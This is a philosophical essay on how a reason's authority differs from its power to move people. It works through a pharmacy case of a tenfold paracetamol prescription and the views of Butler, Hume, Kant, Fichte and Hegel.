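# The authority of reasons and their causal power

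## Whether a reason is good and whether it moves anyone

The authority of a reason is its standing to settle what it would be correct to believe or do. Its causal power is its capacity to produce effects, such as a belief, a decision or a movement of the hand. People often do what they have good reason to do because of that reason. But a smoker can accept every medical argument against the next cigarette and still light it, and a juror can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, such as annoyance at the defendant's manner. Philosophers have argued since at least the eighteenth century about how a reason's authority bears on its power, and their answers shape their views on morality, action and the mind.

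We can ask of any reason whether it supports what someone offers it for, and whether it makes anything happen. A case from a pharmacy shows the difference between these two questions fairly well.

### One prescription, four counters

A 20 kg child has a fever. At the usual 15 mg of paracetamol per kilogram of body weight, she should get 300 mg, which is 12.5 ml of the weaker syrup according to the Irish health service's table, *Weight-based Dosing of Paracetamol in Children* (HSE, 2024). But the doctor has prescribed 3,000 mg.

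Perth Children's Hospital's *Paracetamol*, a dosing guide for staff, warns that mix-ups between milligrams and millilitres have caused tenfold overdoses in young children given the drug by drip. The intravenous fluid contains 10 mg per millilitre, according to SESLHD's *Medicine Guideline for the Safe Use of Paracetamol* (2024), from a health district in Sydney, so anyone who reads a dose in milligrams as millilitres gives ten times too much.

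Guidelines differ on how dangerous the written dose is. It is a single dose of 150 mg per kilogram, while the Perth guide ordinarily allows 60 mg per kilogram over a whole day. *Management of paracetamol overdose using SNAP protocol* (2023), from the Alex, a children's hospital in Brighton, defines a significant ingestion as more than 75 mg per kilogram in a child over six and more than 150 in a younger one, so this dose equals the younger child's threshold but does not exceed it. *Paracetamol poisoning*, from the Royal Children's Hospital in Melbourne, recommends assessment after a single ingestion only above 200 mg per kilogram and describes liver failure and death as uncommon. So it would be wrong to call the dose lethal, but it is ten times too much and may hurt her liver, which is reason enough not to hand it over.

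Suppose four pharmacies receive the prescription. At the first, a careful pharmacist works out the dose, sees the error and refuses to fill the prescription. At the second, a compliant pharmacist sees the same error but fills the prescription anyway, because the doctor who wrote it hates getting telephone calls. At the third, a clerk refuses because he dislikes the customer, without having looked at the dose. The fourth keeps its paracetamol in a cabinet that locks whenever someone keys in a dose above 1,000 mg, and it locks when the prescribed dose is entered.

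| Case | Is there a good reason to refuse? | Does that reason bring about what happens? | Is the result right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful pharmacist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compliant pharmacist | Yes | No | No |
| Clerk | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cabinet | Yes | In part: the figure does, the child's weight does not | Yes |

The column about good reasons has the same entry in every row because the reason depends on the child and the drug, not on who is at the counter. The compliant pharmacist has the same reason as the careful one, in plain view, but it doesn't stop him.

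One way to test the column about causes is to change the dose and see what follows. Had the doctor written 300 mg, the careful pharmacist would have filled the prescription and the clerk would still have sent the customer away. The cabinet would also have opened at 300 mg, so it does better than the clerk on this test. But it would have opened at 900 mg too, three times what this child should get. Both Australian guidelines cap a single oral dose at 1,000 mg at any weight, so the limit makes sense as a general precaution, but it catches this error only because the error is so large. Somebody set the limit at 1,000 mg, presumably because larger doses do harm, so a good reason does figure indirectly in the history of the lock. (Real hospitals use milder safeguards, such as the electronic systems SESLHD describes, which alert staff when they prescribe or administer the drug.) It is harder than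 the table suggests to say whether this indirect link is enough for the cabinet to count as responding to that reason.

### Normative, motivating and stated reasons

Alvarez and Way (2024) observe in *Reasons for Action* that most philosophers writing on the subject begin by separating two kinds of reason. A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of a belief or an action, whether or not anyone responds to it. The wording goes back to the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon, and an earlier edition of *Reasons for Action*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also uses it. In the pharmacy, the normative reason is the fact that 3,000 mg is ten times the child's dose. A normative reason connects a fact, an agent and a kind of action, and it has a weight. The customer's hour-long drive is also a reason to fill the prescription, though a poor one. The dose easily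 outweighs it, but the drive still counts in favour. Philosophers call such reasons *pro tanto*, good as far as they go, and a pro tanto reason settles what to do only when no other reason defeats it.

A *motivating reason* is the consideration in the light of which an agent in fact believes or acts. For the careful pharmacist, it is the same as the normative reason. Alvarez (2008) gives the example of someone who has a reason to eat more spinach because she needs iron. If she eats it because she needs iron, that fact is both her normative reason and her motivating reason. Because of cases like this, Jonathan Dancy, a philosopher who has written at length on the distinction, denies that there are two kinds of reason. He holds that people use a single notion of a reason to answer two different questions.

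A good reason for doing something may not be the reason someone does it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a government has a good reason to tax sugary drinks, since the tax will help reduce obesity in children, but it taxes them because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. This motive makes us think less of the government, but it does not weaken the case for the tax.

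The clerk is in the government's position, except that his dislike, though it makes him refuse, isn't strictly a motivating reason, because he doesn't treat it as counting in favour of refusing. His motivating reason, if he has one, will be something like the customer's rudeness last week. Because of cases like this, some philosophers recognise a third kind of reason, the explanatory reason, which accounts for an action without being what the agent had in mind. Othello's jealousy is the stock example. It explains why he kills Desdemona, but the consideration he acts on is that she has been unfaithful, which is false, and nothing justifies the killing.

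Perspectivists, who hold that a person's reasons depend on what she knows or believes, would doubt that the clerk has the good reason the table credits him with, since he never read the figure. On their view, a host who doesn't know that the cake is poisoned can be justified in offering it to his guests. Objectivists reply that the facts alone determine the reasons, and that the host's ignorance excuses the offer without making it right. The objectivist usage seems better here. If a colleague tells the clerk about the dose, she points out a reason for refusing that already existed, and it would be odd to say that she created it by mentioning it. In any case, the dispute doesn't threaten the main distinction, because perspectivists and objectivists have to say the same about the compliant pharmacist, who knows all the relevant facts and fills the prescription.

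A *stated reason* is the reason a speaker or system gives for what it did, whether or not that reason produced the action. Suppose the manager asks the clerk why he turned the customer away. The clerk picks up the prescription, reads it for the first time and answers that the dose was far too high. He is right about the dose, and it is an excellent reason for refusing, but it had no part in his refusal.

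The United States Supreme Court faced a similar question in June 2019, when it ruled on the Secretary of Commerce's decision to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. The Court held that the decision violated neither the Constitution's Enumeration Clause nor the Census Act, and that the evidence before the agency supported it (Congressional Research Service, 2019). Five justices still found it unlawful because the evidence did not match the Secretary's explanation that the Justice Department wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act (SCOTUSblog, *Department of Commerce v. New York*), and the case went back to the agency. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that an agency may have "both stated and unstated reasons" (Route Fifty, *Supreme Court Rejects ‘Contrived’ Defense of Citizenship Question on 2020 Census*, 2019), but he objected that the only stated one "seems to have been contrived".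 The parallel with the clerk is imperfect, since a court can find a decision lawful and adequately supported without finding that it was the right decision. But the judges did treat the support for the decision and the genuineness of the explanation as separate matters.

### Butler on conscience

The classic statement of the difference between authority and power long predates this vocabulary. It is in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, which the Anglican clergyman Joseph Butler published in 1726 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Joseph Butler's Moral Philosophy*).

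In the second sermon he answers an objection. Animals act according to their nature when they follow whichever instinct is strongest at the moment. Human beings have conscience as well as appetites. Why, then, doesn't a man who follows his strongest appetite follow his nature as faithfully as one who follows his conscience?

In his reply, Butler compares an animal that is lured into a trap by bait and dies with a man who foresees the same ruin and rushes into it for a moment's pleasure. Butler thinks the animal acts naturally and the man unnaturally. He concludes that reasonable self-love must be superior to appetite in some way that has nothing to do with strength, and he calls this a difference "in nature and in kind". The man's action can't be unnatural merely because it goes against self-love, which is one part of his nature, since holding back would have gone against another part, his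 appetite. Nor can it be unnatural because he went against his strongest impulse, since he followed that impulse.

Butler then makes the same case for conscience. Appetite tends towards its object whatever the means, while conscience surveys the appetites and approves or condemns them. Judgment and direction are part of the very idea of conscience, so Butler calls it usurpation when an appetite overpowers it. He takes the comparison from civil government, where everyone can distinguish what a person is able to do from what the law entitles him to do, and in the third sermon he compares human nature to a constitution under a supreme authority. A general who shuts down a parliament by force has the power to do so but no legal right. Similarly, conscience keeps its authority however often people disobey it, and Butler writes that "had it power, as it has manifest authority, it would absolutely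 govern the world."

Butler's last argument is a reduction to absurdity. If inward principles differed only in strength, a man who murders his father would be acting on the strongest principle in him. His action would fit his nature perfectly, and we would have to approve of it exactly as we approve of a son's kindness. I think this shows that ranking principles by strength cannot replace ranking them by authority.

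Butler's account does not show where the authority of conscience comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Butler describes an objection on this point by the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Either the rules of conscience are reasonable in themselves, in which case their authority comes from reason, or they are arbitrary commands, in which case it is hard to see why anyone should obey them. Some interpreters think Butler can answer this objection only by appealing to God, who designed human beings for virtue, while others think the facts about human nature are enough.

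Butler was also writing about a faculty rather than a single reason. He held that conscience presides over everything else in the mind, whereas a better reason can outweigh a pro tanto one. But a reason's authority, like that of conscience, does not depend on being obeyed. The compliant pharmacist's decision to fill the prescription does not make 3,000 mg a suitable dose. *The Child Is the Parent of the Geist* (Moynihan, 2019), a review of a book on mind and artificial general intelligence, draws a related contrast between intelligence as the power to be correct and intelligence as mere power.

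### What the distinction leaves in dispute

Someone can accept all of this and still ask whether a reason's authority reduces to its power to move people. "The dose is wrong" might just mean that trained pharmacists refuse such doses. That view looks weak, since a tenfold dose would be just as dangerous to the child's liver if pharmacists commonly filled such prescriptions. The claim might instead mean that refusing serves something the pharmacist already wants. That view is harder to dismiss, and it has able defenders.

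Another dispute is over whether a reason must be able to move people in order to have authority. Butler thought that conscience keeps its right when people ignore it, but he also assumed that it has some influence on them. A reason that could never move anybody, however clearly they thought, would be stranger than a conscience that people ignore. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds it plausible that normative reasons should be able to motivate people, though they often fail to, and equally plausible that moral reasons apply to people whatever they want. These two claims are hard to reconcile. Suppose that the compliant pharmacist cares nothing for children and that sound reflection would never change him. It is then hard to explain what makes the dose a reason *for him* to refuse, though it is tempting to insist that it still is one.

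Finally, what must a thing be like to be subject to the authority of reasons at all? The compliant pharmacist has done wrong, but a cabinet that jams open is only broken, and any blame goes to the people who built or maintain it. If an engineer adds a scale and programs the cabinet to multiply the child's weight by 15, it locks at 900 mg, opens at 300 mg and matches the careful pharmacist's decision on every dose of paracetamol. The cabinet may then have everything it needs, or it may still lack sapience, the philosopher Robert Brandom's word for the capacity to make claims and be answerable for them. If a customer disputes the refusal, the pharmacist can defend it, or check the weight again and admit that she misread it, but the cabinet can do neither.

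## Kant on reason's right to judge and its power to act

Butler argued that conscience has authority over the appetites, and he took for granted that it has some power over them too. Thirteen years later David Hume denied that reason has either. *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), sets out to prove that reason alone can never move anyone to act and can never oppose a passion. Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy depends on the claim that reason can move us by itself, so it fails if Hume is right, though Kant did not answer this section point by point.

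### Hume's case against reason as a motive

Hume recognises only two kinds of reasoning. Demonstration compares ideas, as in mathematics, and probable reasoning uses experience to work out causes and effects. He thinks demonstration alone moves nobody to act. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. Probable reasoning tells people how to get what they want or avoid what they fear, but nobody cares that one thing causes another if he is indifferent to both. For Hume, the impulse to act comes from the prospect of pleasure or pain, and reasoning only directs it. He therefore concludes that reason alone never produces an action.

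Hume infers that reason cannot restrain a passion either. Only an opposing impulse could do that, and if reason could supply one, it could also produce an action when nothing opposed it. So he writes, "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". When people describe a struggle between reason and passion, they must be describing a struggle between two passions, one of them so calm that they mistake it for reason. Kindness to children is one of his examples of a passion that can be this calm. He would say that when the careful pharmacist multiplies 20 by 15 and refuses to hand over 3,000 mg, the arithmetic helps her see what the syrup might do, but her concern for the child stops her.

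In a separate argument, Hume says that a passion is not a copy of anything, so it can't be true or false. A man's anger no more refers to something else than his thirst or his height does. Reason is concerned only with truth and falsehood, so no passion can be contrary to it. We may call a passion unreasonable if it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that won't work, but strictly speaking the belief is at fault. Hume can therefore say that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. By this standard the compliant pharmacist reasons well, since he knows what the dose may do and filling the prescription is an effective way to avoid a telephone call.

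Hume uses two arguments for the same conclusion, but the argument from the two kinds of reasoning denies reason causal power, while the argument from truth and falsehood denies it authority over our ends. Even if desires can't be true or false, a judgment may still produce one. It is also doubtful that passions represent nothing, since anger, unlike height, is normally directed at somebody for something. The causal argument is stronger, but it relies on Hume's list of what reason does, which is incomplete if reason can also lay down a law for the will, as Kant thinks.

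In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a later section of the *Treatise*, Hume applies the result to morality. Moral opinions influence conduct, since people often hold back from an action because they think it unjust. Reason alone has no such influence, so moral rules are not conclusions of reason. The inference is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny that reason is inert. Hume adds that knowing virtue is different from conforming the will to it, so anyone who thinks that moral laws bind every rational being must also show that knowledge of them necessarily affects every well-disposed mind. He thinks nobody can show this in advance of experience, because we learn only from experience what causes what.

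Hume accepts that reasoning can be the "mediate cause" of an action, by prompting or directing a passion. This is one reason it is risky to identify him with his modern followers. The chapter *Hume and the Debate on ‘Motivating Reasons’* concludes that he does not belong in the modern debates over motivation, where the official "Humean" position is that belief alone cannot motivate action.

Kant agrees with Hume that morality influences us and that an inert faculty could not be its source. He concludes that reason is not inert.

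### The right to use a concept

Kant first separated authority from causes in his theory of knowledge. In *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he borrows the lawyers' distinction between the question of fact in a case and the question of right. A squatter can explain how he came to be living in a house without showing that he has any right to it. Similarly, Kant thinks an account of how people acquired a concept answers only the question of fact. He uses the legal term *deduction* for an argument that answers the question of right. Fate and fortune are his examples of concepts that people use freely although they can't show a right to them.

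We need to show that we are entitled to use the concept of a cause, because it implies more than we observe. Someone who says that the sun warmed a stone means that the stone had to get warm in the sun, though she has seen only that it did. Hume traced this idea of necessity to habit. Even if he is right about how the concept arises, his account doesn't settle whether we are entitled to apply it to the stone.

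Kant's own answer begins with what the senses and the understanding each contribute. The senses are receptive because, as Haag puts it in *Faculties in Kant and German Idealism*, we can't choose what we perceive. The understanding is active. It combines what the senses supply and judges it using concepts, which the *Critique of Pure Reason* traces to the "spontaneity of thought". Kant calls thought spontaneous because the mind judges by its own laws and doesn't merely react to something outside it. Cause is one of twelve basic concepts, or categories, that he derives from the forms of judgment, and it corresponds to "if this, then that" judgments.

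Kant illustrates the category of cause with freezing water. To perceive the freezing, we have to represent the water as first liquid and then solid. We have to think of this order as belonging to the water itself and not just to our perceptions, since we may also see the roof of a house before its door, although neither existed before the other. Kant holds that we can think of the order this way only if we think of the change as following a rule, and so as having a cause. Without the concept of cause, we couldn't experience the events from which Hume says our habits arise. This gives us the right to use the concept, but only for things that we could experience.

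In the second edition (1787), Kant ends this argument by considering a rival account, in which our creator implanted the concept of cause in us as a disposition to think in a certain way and made that disposition agree with the course of nature. Sandford, in *Spontaneous generation*, explains that Kant names the alternatives after theories of how living things arise. Kant treats the implanted disposition as a kind of preformation and likens the empiricist's account to spontaneous generation. He calls his own view the epigenesis of pure reason, after the theory that an organism's form develops and does not exist ready-made in the germ.

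Kant rejects the implanted disposition, even though it would never mislead us, because the concept of cause would then lose the necessity it is supposed to have. We could no longer say that the effect must follow from the cause in the object, only that we are built so that we cannot think otherwise. He adds that this is what a sceptic would most want, and that arguing about it would be pointless, since nobody can refute what a person says about how he himself is built.

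Kant goes further here than Butler did. The thinker in his example is always correct because of a reliable mechanism, yet Kant denies that she has a right to judge. Reliabilists, who count a true belief as knowledge if a reliable process produced it, would disagree. They can fairly point out that the way someone got a concept doesn't change what she says with it. A woman with the implanted concept still says that the sun warmed the stone, not that she can't help thinking so. But Kant's complaint still holds as a point about how she could defend her claim, since she can only cite her own make-up if someone asks her why the warmth *had* to follow.

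It is less clear that Kant's own view escapes the complaint. He also traces the categories to the human understanding, and he admits that we can't explain why we have these and no others. Haag would reply that Kant posits a faculty only because something has to perform a certain function if we are to refer to objects at all. It doesn't matter what sort of thing performs it, so Kant isn't describing the mind's psychological make-up. Benzenberg (2024), in *The Power of Reason*, brings the faculties closer to psychology. He argues that they are also powers of inner sense, through which we are aware of our own mental states, and that the demands they make on us rest on the laws that constitute them. His reading makes it easier to see how the same faculty could have both authority and causal power. But a law of that kind looks like one more fact about how we are built. To answer the complaint,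 Kant needs something like Haag's point. Someone without the categories would have no thoughts about objects at all, rather than different ones.

### Acting on the idea of a law

To answer Hume, Kant has to show that reason can move the will as well as entitle us to judge. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he writes that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its *idea* of a law. A stone falls without any idea of gravity, whereas the careful pharmacist acts on her idea of the dosing rule, which she can misremember, misapply or ignore. In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant accordingly describes the will as rational beings' power "to determine their causality by the conception of rules".

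Hume anticipated this kind of reply. He describes a sapling that grows up beneath an oak and eventually destroys it, and asks how this differs from a child's murder of a parent. If someone answers that the sapling has no will, Hume says that a will would only be a different cause of the same relations. Kant can reply that a will is a different *kind* of cause, because the murderer, unlike the sapling, acts on a principle that he and others can examine and reject.

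Kant calls the principle on which a person acts her *maxim*. Many maxims depend on something she wants. "If I want to keep my licence, I must check the doses" does not bind a pharmacist who is about to retire and no longer wants her licence. We learn only from experience what people want, so no principle of this type can bind every rational being. If a law does, it must move people by its form alone, that is, by its fitness to hold for everyone, and not by offering them something they desire. Kant's fundamental law therefore requires us to act only on maxims that could serve as universal laws. A witness who is tempted to lie, for example, can see that statements could not count as proof if a universal law allowed people to make them falsely on purpose. So far the argument is conditional. It describes what a moral law would have to be like, and Hume could accept it while denying that there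 is such a law.

An *ought* of this sort doesn't describe anything that happens. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant observes that the understanding can know of nature only what is, was or will be. Asking what ought to happen in nature makes no more sense than asking what properties a circle ought to have. However many natural causes drive a person to want something, they can't make it true that she ought to want it. Reason can also declare an action necessary that has never happened and perhaps never will. Hegel later complained that an ought so remote from what happens is powerless, but Kant does not intend it to be. He takes the commands we give ourselves as a sign that we regard reason as a cause.

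How could reason be a cause if every event already has a natural cause? Kant treats this as the third of his *antinomies*, pairs of opposed arguments that both look sound. One side argues that natural causes can't be the only ones, because each is an event that needed an earlier cause. If the series goes back forever, it never reaches a sufficient cause, so something must have begun a series by itself. The other side replies that nothing in such a cause's previous state would explain why it started to act, and that this would break the connection between earlier and later on which experience depends.

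Kant thinks that both sides can be right if events in space and time are only *appearances*, things as they present themselves to minds like ours. Every action, considered as an appearance, has natural causes, but the agent as she is in herself may still be free with respect to it. The argument for a first beginning is not very convincing, since every member of an endless series does have a cause. But Kant needs little from it, because he only wants to show that freedom and natural causation don't contradict each other. He later says that speculative reason keeps a place open for freedom but can't fill it.

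### The gallows and the fact of reason

Kant uses an example to show how he thinks we can fill this gap. A man claims that his lust is irresistible whenever the opportunity arises. Kant asks whether he would still give in if a gallows stood in front of the house and he knew that he would be hanged on it right afterwards. Clearly he would control himself. Kant then imagines that the man's ruler orders him, on pain of the same death, to give false evidence against an honourable person. The man may not dare to say that he would refuse, but he has to admit that he could. He judges that he can refuse because he is aware that he ought to, and Kant says that without the moral law the man would never have known that he is free.

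Hume can easily explain the lustful man, whose fear of death is stronger than his desire. If the witness refused to lie, Hume could explain that too, by pity for the victim or a calm but very strong hatred of injustice. So the example doesn't prove that reason alone has ever moved anyone. Kant claims only that it shows how we come to know that we are free. Even this is open to doubt, because someone who was unable to refuse might feel just as strongly that he ought to. If nobody can be obliged to do what he is unable to do, the witness has to be sure that he is obliged to refuse before he can be sure that he is able to.

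Kant calls our awareness of the moral law a *fact of reason*. He says we can't derive it from a prior awareness of freedom, because we have none, and we can't learn it from experience, but it "forces itself on us". In the *Groundwork*, Kant had tried to argue from freedom to the moral law. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, he gives up hope of deducing the law and uses it as the premise from which to deduce freedom. In the preface, he calls freedom the only idea of speculative reason whose possibility we know *a priori* (independently of experience), though we have no insight into it.

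Kant's appeal to a moral law that forces itself on us and needs no justification looks like the answer he had refused to accept about causes. There he insisted that being unable to think otherwise gives nobody a right to judge. He can reply that the moral law applies to every being with reason and will, including God, whereas an implanted disposition might vary between species. He also says that the law has a "credential", because it gives a definite content to the idea of freedom, which speculative reason needed but could not supply. Neither reply would satisfy someone who suspects that his sense of duty came from his parents and teachers, because he may experience the law as binding on all rational beings and still owe that experience to his upbringing.

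Kant is more convincing when he describes how people judge themselves. In his example, a man who loses at cards may be annoyed at his folly, but if he wins by cheating he must despise himself, even though he is richer. The cheat is judging himself by some standard other than his own advantage. Hume would agree, but say that the standard comes from sentiment.

### Respect

Kant holds that an action has moral worth only if the law determines the will directly. If the law takes effect only because the agent already has some helpful feeling, the action has *legality*, meaning that it conforms to the law, but not *morality*. A pharmacist who turned down the prescription only for fear of an inquest would act legally in this sense. But Kant also accepts that finite beings with desires need a motive to overcome those desires. He therefore needs a feeling that the law itself produces, and he thinks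 respect is such a feeling.

Kant explains step by step how respect for the moral law arises. All our inclinations rest on feeling, so whatever checks them also affects our feelings, at first painfully. The moral law limits a person's love of herself to what agrees with the law. It also humbles her by striking down her *self-conceit*, her tendency to treat her own wishes as if they were laws. But when something humbles us in our own judgment, we also respect it. Removing an obstacle helps a movement along as much as a push would, so weakening her self-conceit gives the law more influence on her decision. Kant says that when he meets a humble man who is more upright than himself, "my mind bows whether I choose it or not", however high he holds his head. A thing such as a mountain may astonish us, but Kant denies that we can respect it in this way.

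Kant holds that feeling is part of moral action, but that it results from our recognition of the moral law and does not give the law its authority over us. If he is right, Hume had the order wrong. Kant supports his view with a good argument against some philosophers who explain conscience by the distress a wrongdoer feels at the thought of what he has done. The wrongdoer will feel this distress only if he already recognises a duty that he has failed to carry out, so the distress can't be the source of the idea of duty.

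Respect for the moral law does not fully answer Hume's demand for an *a priori* connection between moral knowledge and the will. Kant calls respect the only feeling that we can know *a priori*, but his reasoning shows only that we will feel the check if the law checks our inclinations, and Hume doubted that a law of reason could check them at all.

### The freedom of a turnspit

Kant rejects the view that an action is free if its causes lie inside the agent, in her own ideas and desires. Some philosophers thought this view made his trouble with natural causes unnecessary, but he calls it a "wretched subterfuge". We say that a projectile in flight moves freely and that a clock moves its own hands, but this isn't the freedom that responsibility requires. Replacing the clock's springs with ideas wouldn't give it that freedom. Kant takes from Leibniz the term *automaton spirituale*, or spiritual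 automaton, for a being that ideas drive as matter drives a machine. If our freedom were only this, he says, it would be "nothing better than the freedom of a turnspit", a kitchen device that turns roasting meat by itself once wound up.

Kant's argument for the insult is that if every event in time necessarily follows from earlier events, so does every action. Nobody controls the past, so at the moment of acting nobody controls what the past makes necessary. This holds whether the earlier events were movements of wheels or thoughts in the agent's mind.

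Kant extends the point to self-awareness. If we existed only in time and God had made us, we would be like the automata of Jacques de Vaucanson, a French engineer who built lifelike mechanical figures. A conscious automaton would be a "thinking automaton", but it would be deluded if it took its awareness of its own spontaneity for freedom. Kant is similarly cautious in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, where he says that we call ourselves intelligences because of the spontaneity of our thinking, but that we can't on this basis know ourselves as self-active beings.

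The careful pharmacist refuses because of what she thinks, which sets her apart from the clerk, but for Kant that is not enough. A critic can reply that the turnspit is a poor model of her, because it goes through the same motions whatever is on the spit. She would have filled the prescription if it had been for 300 mg, and would have corrected her arithmetic if a colleague had found a mistake in it. The critic can hold that responsibility requires only this sort of control, and some modern causal theories of action build on this view. Kant's argument doesn't refute the critic, because it assumes that a responsible person must have been able to act differently given exactly the same past.

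### What reason's causality adds

Kant accepts that human conduct can be fully explained by natural causes. He says that if we knew every motive a man had and every circumstance that could influence him, we could calculate his conduct as surely as an eclipse and still maintain that he is free. It is hard to see what this leaves for reason to do. Suppose a psychologist explains the careful pharmacist's refusal by her training, her habits and the figure she read. This explanation already accounts for what she would have done if the dose had been smaller.

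Henry Allison and Christine Korsgaard, two of Kant's best-known modern interpreters, reply that reason's causality is not an extra force. They read the distinction between appearances and things in themselves as one between two standpoints on the same agent. We look for causes when we explain what the pharmacist did, but she can't treat herself that way when she is deciding what to do, because a prediction that she will refuse gives her no reason to refuse. Korsgaard stresses that anyone who deliberates has to regard the choice as her own. Allison stresses that a desire moves a rational agent to act only when she takes it up into her maxim and so treats it as a reason.

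This explains reason's authority well, and it doesn't require anyone to believe in choices outside time. It explains reason's power less well, because we may be wrong to think of ourselves as free, even if we have to do so when we deliberate. Kant goes further and writes that the moral law proves that freedom "really belongs" to beings who recognise the law as binding on them.

Eric Watkins reads Kant as making a claim about what there is. On this reading, causes are things that exercise their powers, not events that come before other events, and a free agent, as she is in herself, has a real causal power. By exercising it, she grounds the character from which her actions in time follow. This fits Kant's remark that reason, through its ideas, becomes "an efficient cause in the field of experience". It also fits his view that we blame even children thought to be born villains because we suppose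 that their conduct has expressed a free causality from their early youth.

A choice outside time can't come after the pharmacist reads the prescription, so it is hard to understand how it could be a response to what the prescription says. Her character also has causes from before her birth. She shares that past with everyone else, so her timeless choice would somehow have to fit with all of theirs.

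Kant's language about causes favours Watkins, on the whole. But Kant also warns that he is using the notion of cause for a practical purpose and not to gain knowledge of objects, which favours Allison and Korsgaard. On both readings, natural causes already explain why the pharmacist refuses 3,000 mg and would have dispensed 300. If reason's causality adds anything, it makes her responsible for the refusal.

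In the last part of the *Groundwork*, Kant says that human reason is quite unable to explain how pure reason can be practical, and that trying to do so is a waste of effort. Three years later he still calls the question of how a law can directly determine the will "an insoluble problem", and says it is the same as the question of how a free will is possible. He thinks all we can do is defend freedom against those who claim to have shown that it is impossible.

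Hume's explanations stop too, so it would be unfair to hold this against Kant alone. Hume can't say why the prospect of pain produces aversion, only that it regularly does. Kant similarly says that our insight ends once we reach fundamental powers. But Hume can appeal to experience to show that aversion has the power he claims for it. Kant rules out experience as evidence for the power of pure reason, and he grants that we may never find one example of perfect obedience to the moral law. If we watched the careful pharmacist for years, we still couldn't tell whether she acts from respect for the law or from fear of an inquest.

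## Fichte, Hegel and Schelling on whether reason makes itself real

Kant gave reason full authority over the will but held that nobody could observe its causal power. The German philosophers after him thought this was a fault in his theory, not just a limit on what people can know. Kant's "fact of reason" seemed to them to leave reason's authority unexplained, and a law about what ought to happen seemed idle if it played no part in what does happen.

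Critics of idealism have often objected that mere ideas can't make anything happen, as Tolley notes in *The Metaphysics of Powers in Kant and Hegel*. Tolley thinks the objection is unfair to Kant and Hegel, who both believed in real powers over and above ideas. Kant's successors disagreed about whether reason has such a power itself or depends on something else for it.

### Fichte and the self as a task

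Johann Gottlieb Fichte (1762–1814) begins his *System of Ethics* (1798) much as Kant might have, with the claim that we find ourselves compelled to do certain things purely for their own sake. But Fichte wants to derive this compulsion from what it is to be a self. Wood reconstructs the derivation in *Fichte's Deduction of the Moral Principle*.

Fichte claims that when you think of a wall, and then of whoever is thinking of the wall, you find an activity of determining yourself, which he calls willing. If something outside you caused this activity, you would not be determining yourself. Nor would you be if it happened by chance, because a choice made on no ground is just an accident. So an act of will must contain a standard for how to perform it. The standard has to come from your own activity, but you can't be free to alter it whenever you like, or it would not be a standard. Wood therefore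 describes the self as "something to be done", and says that for Fichte moral authority is the authority of our own freedom.

Fichte compares the will to a compressed steel spring, which pushes back with a force of its own. The comparison is limited, because the metal determines how the spring moves and the spring cannot choose otherwise. A person can be free in form, by choosing for herself, and still fail to choose as a free being should. The compliant pharmacist would be an example.

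Fichte's account explains more than Kant's but may not explain enough. Even if every choice needs some standard, the pharmacist has one: avoiding trouble with doctors. Fichte would answer that this standard comes from an aversion the pharmacist happens to have, not from his freedom. But Wood grants that Fichte's principle is purely formal at this stage and doesn't specify what anyone should do, so it can't yet be used to show that the pharmacist should have protected the child.

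### The summons

Two years earlier, in *Foundations of Natural Right*, Fichte had asked how anyone first becomes aware of herself as an agent. To be aware of acting, she needs an object to act on, and she must already have grasped that object. But Fichte thinks that grasping an object involves some awareness of her own activity. Each moment of self-awareness therefore presupposes an earlier one, and there is no first moment.

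Fichte tries to solve this problem by looking for an object that consists in a call on the subject's own activity. He thinks only a *summons* (*Aufforderung*) from another being fits. He describes it as the subject's "being-determined to be self-determining". She gets the idea of her freedom from outside, as something she ought to exercise.

A summons works differently from an ordinary cause. If a father pushes his daughter towards the door, she moves whether or not she understands him, but if he asks her to come, she has to understand the request and can stay where she is. Fichte says that she acts freely even if she refuses, because she now knows that someone has asked something of her.

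Fichte also argues that only a rational being can issue a summons. An observer can read a purpose into almost anything, so the appearance of design is not a strict enough test. Fichte instead counts an event as a summons only if it would make no sense unless its purpose were to produce understanding. When people say that nature teaches us lessons, they don't mean that storms occur in order to teach. A pharmacist may learn something when the cabinet locks, but the lock is there to keep the drug in. If the cabinet also displayed "check the child's weight", Fichte could trace the summons to whoever wrote the message.

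Fichte concludes that a human being becomes human only among other human beings, and that bringing up a child means summoning it to act freely. He then has to explain who brought up the first couple, and he answers that a spirit did, citing an "old, venerable document". Needing a spirit is a serious weakness in the argument. He could have avoided it by saying that self-awareness develops gradually, through exchanges that a child only half understands, but then becoming an agent would not require any single event.

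Fichte's argument works better as an account of how people become answerable to each other. Someone who summons me to act holds back from forcing me and leaves me room to choose, so he treats me as free. If I respond in kind, each of us has acknowledged the other as free. If he later takes my freedom away, I can accuse him of contradicting what he conceded and appeal to a law that binds us both. Hegel developed this idea of mutual recognition, and Brandom later drew on Hegel's version.

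Fichte denies that this obligation comes from the moral law. He traces it to "the law of thought", which requires people to be consistent, and *Fichte's Practical Response to the Problem of Other Minds* (2018) likewise finds no distinctively moral implications in the summons. But a summons can give someone a reason without forcing him to act on it. A robber can admit that he is inconsistent and still keep the purse. Fichte sees this problem, and later in the book he proposes laws of coercion, enforced by the police. These laws would work with mechanical necessity, so that anyone who aims at a wrong brings about the opposite of what he wants.

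### Hegel on the impotent ought

G. W. F. Hegel (1770–1831) thought that Kant and Fichte had both separated reason from reality and then failed to reunite them. Alfredo Ferrarin, writing in Heidemann's *Kant and German Idealism* (2016), sums up Hegel's complaint against Kant as the paradox that Kant exalts reason as an absolute tribunal and then leaves it powerless. Ferrarin thinks the complaint is one-sided, since Kant's reason also gives nature its laws.

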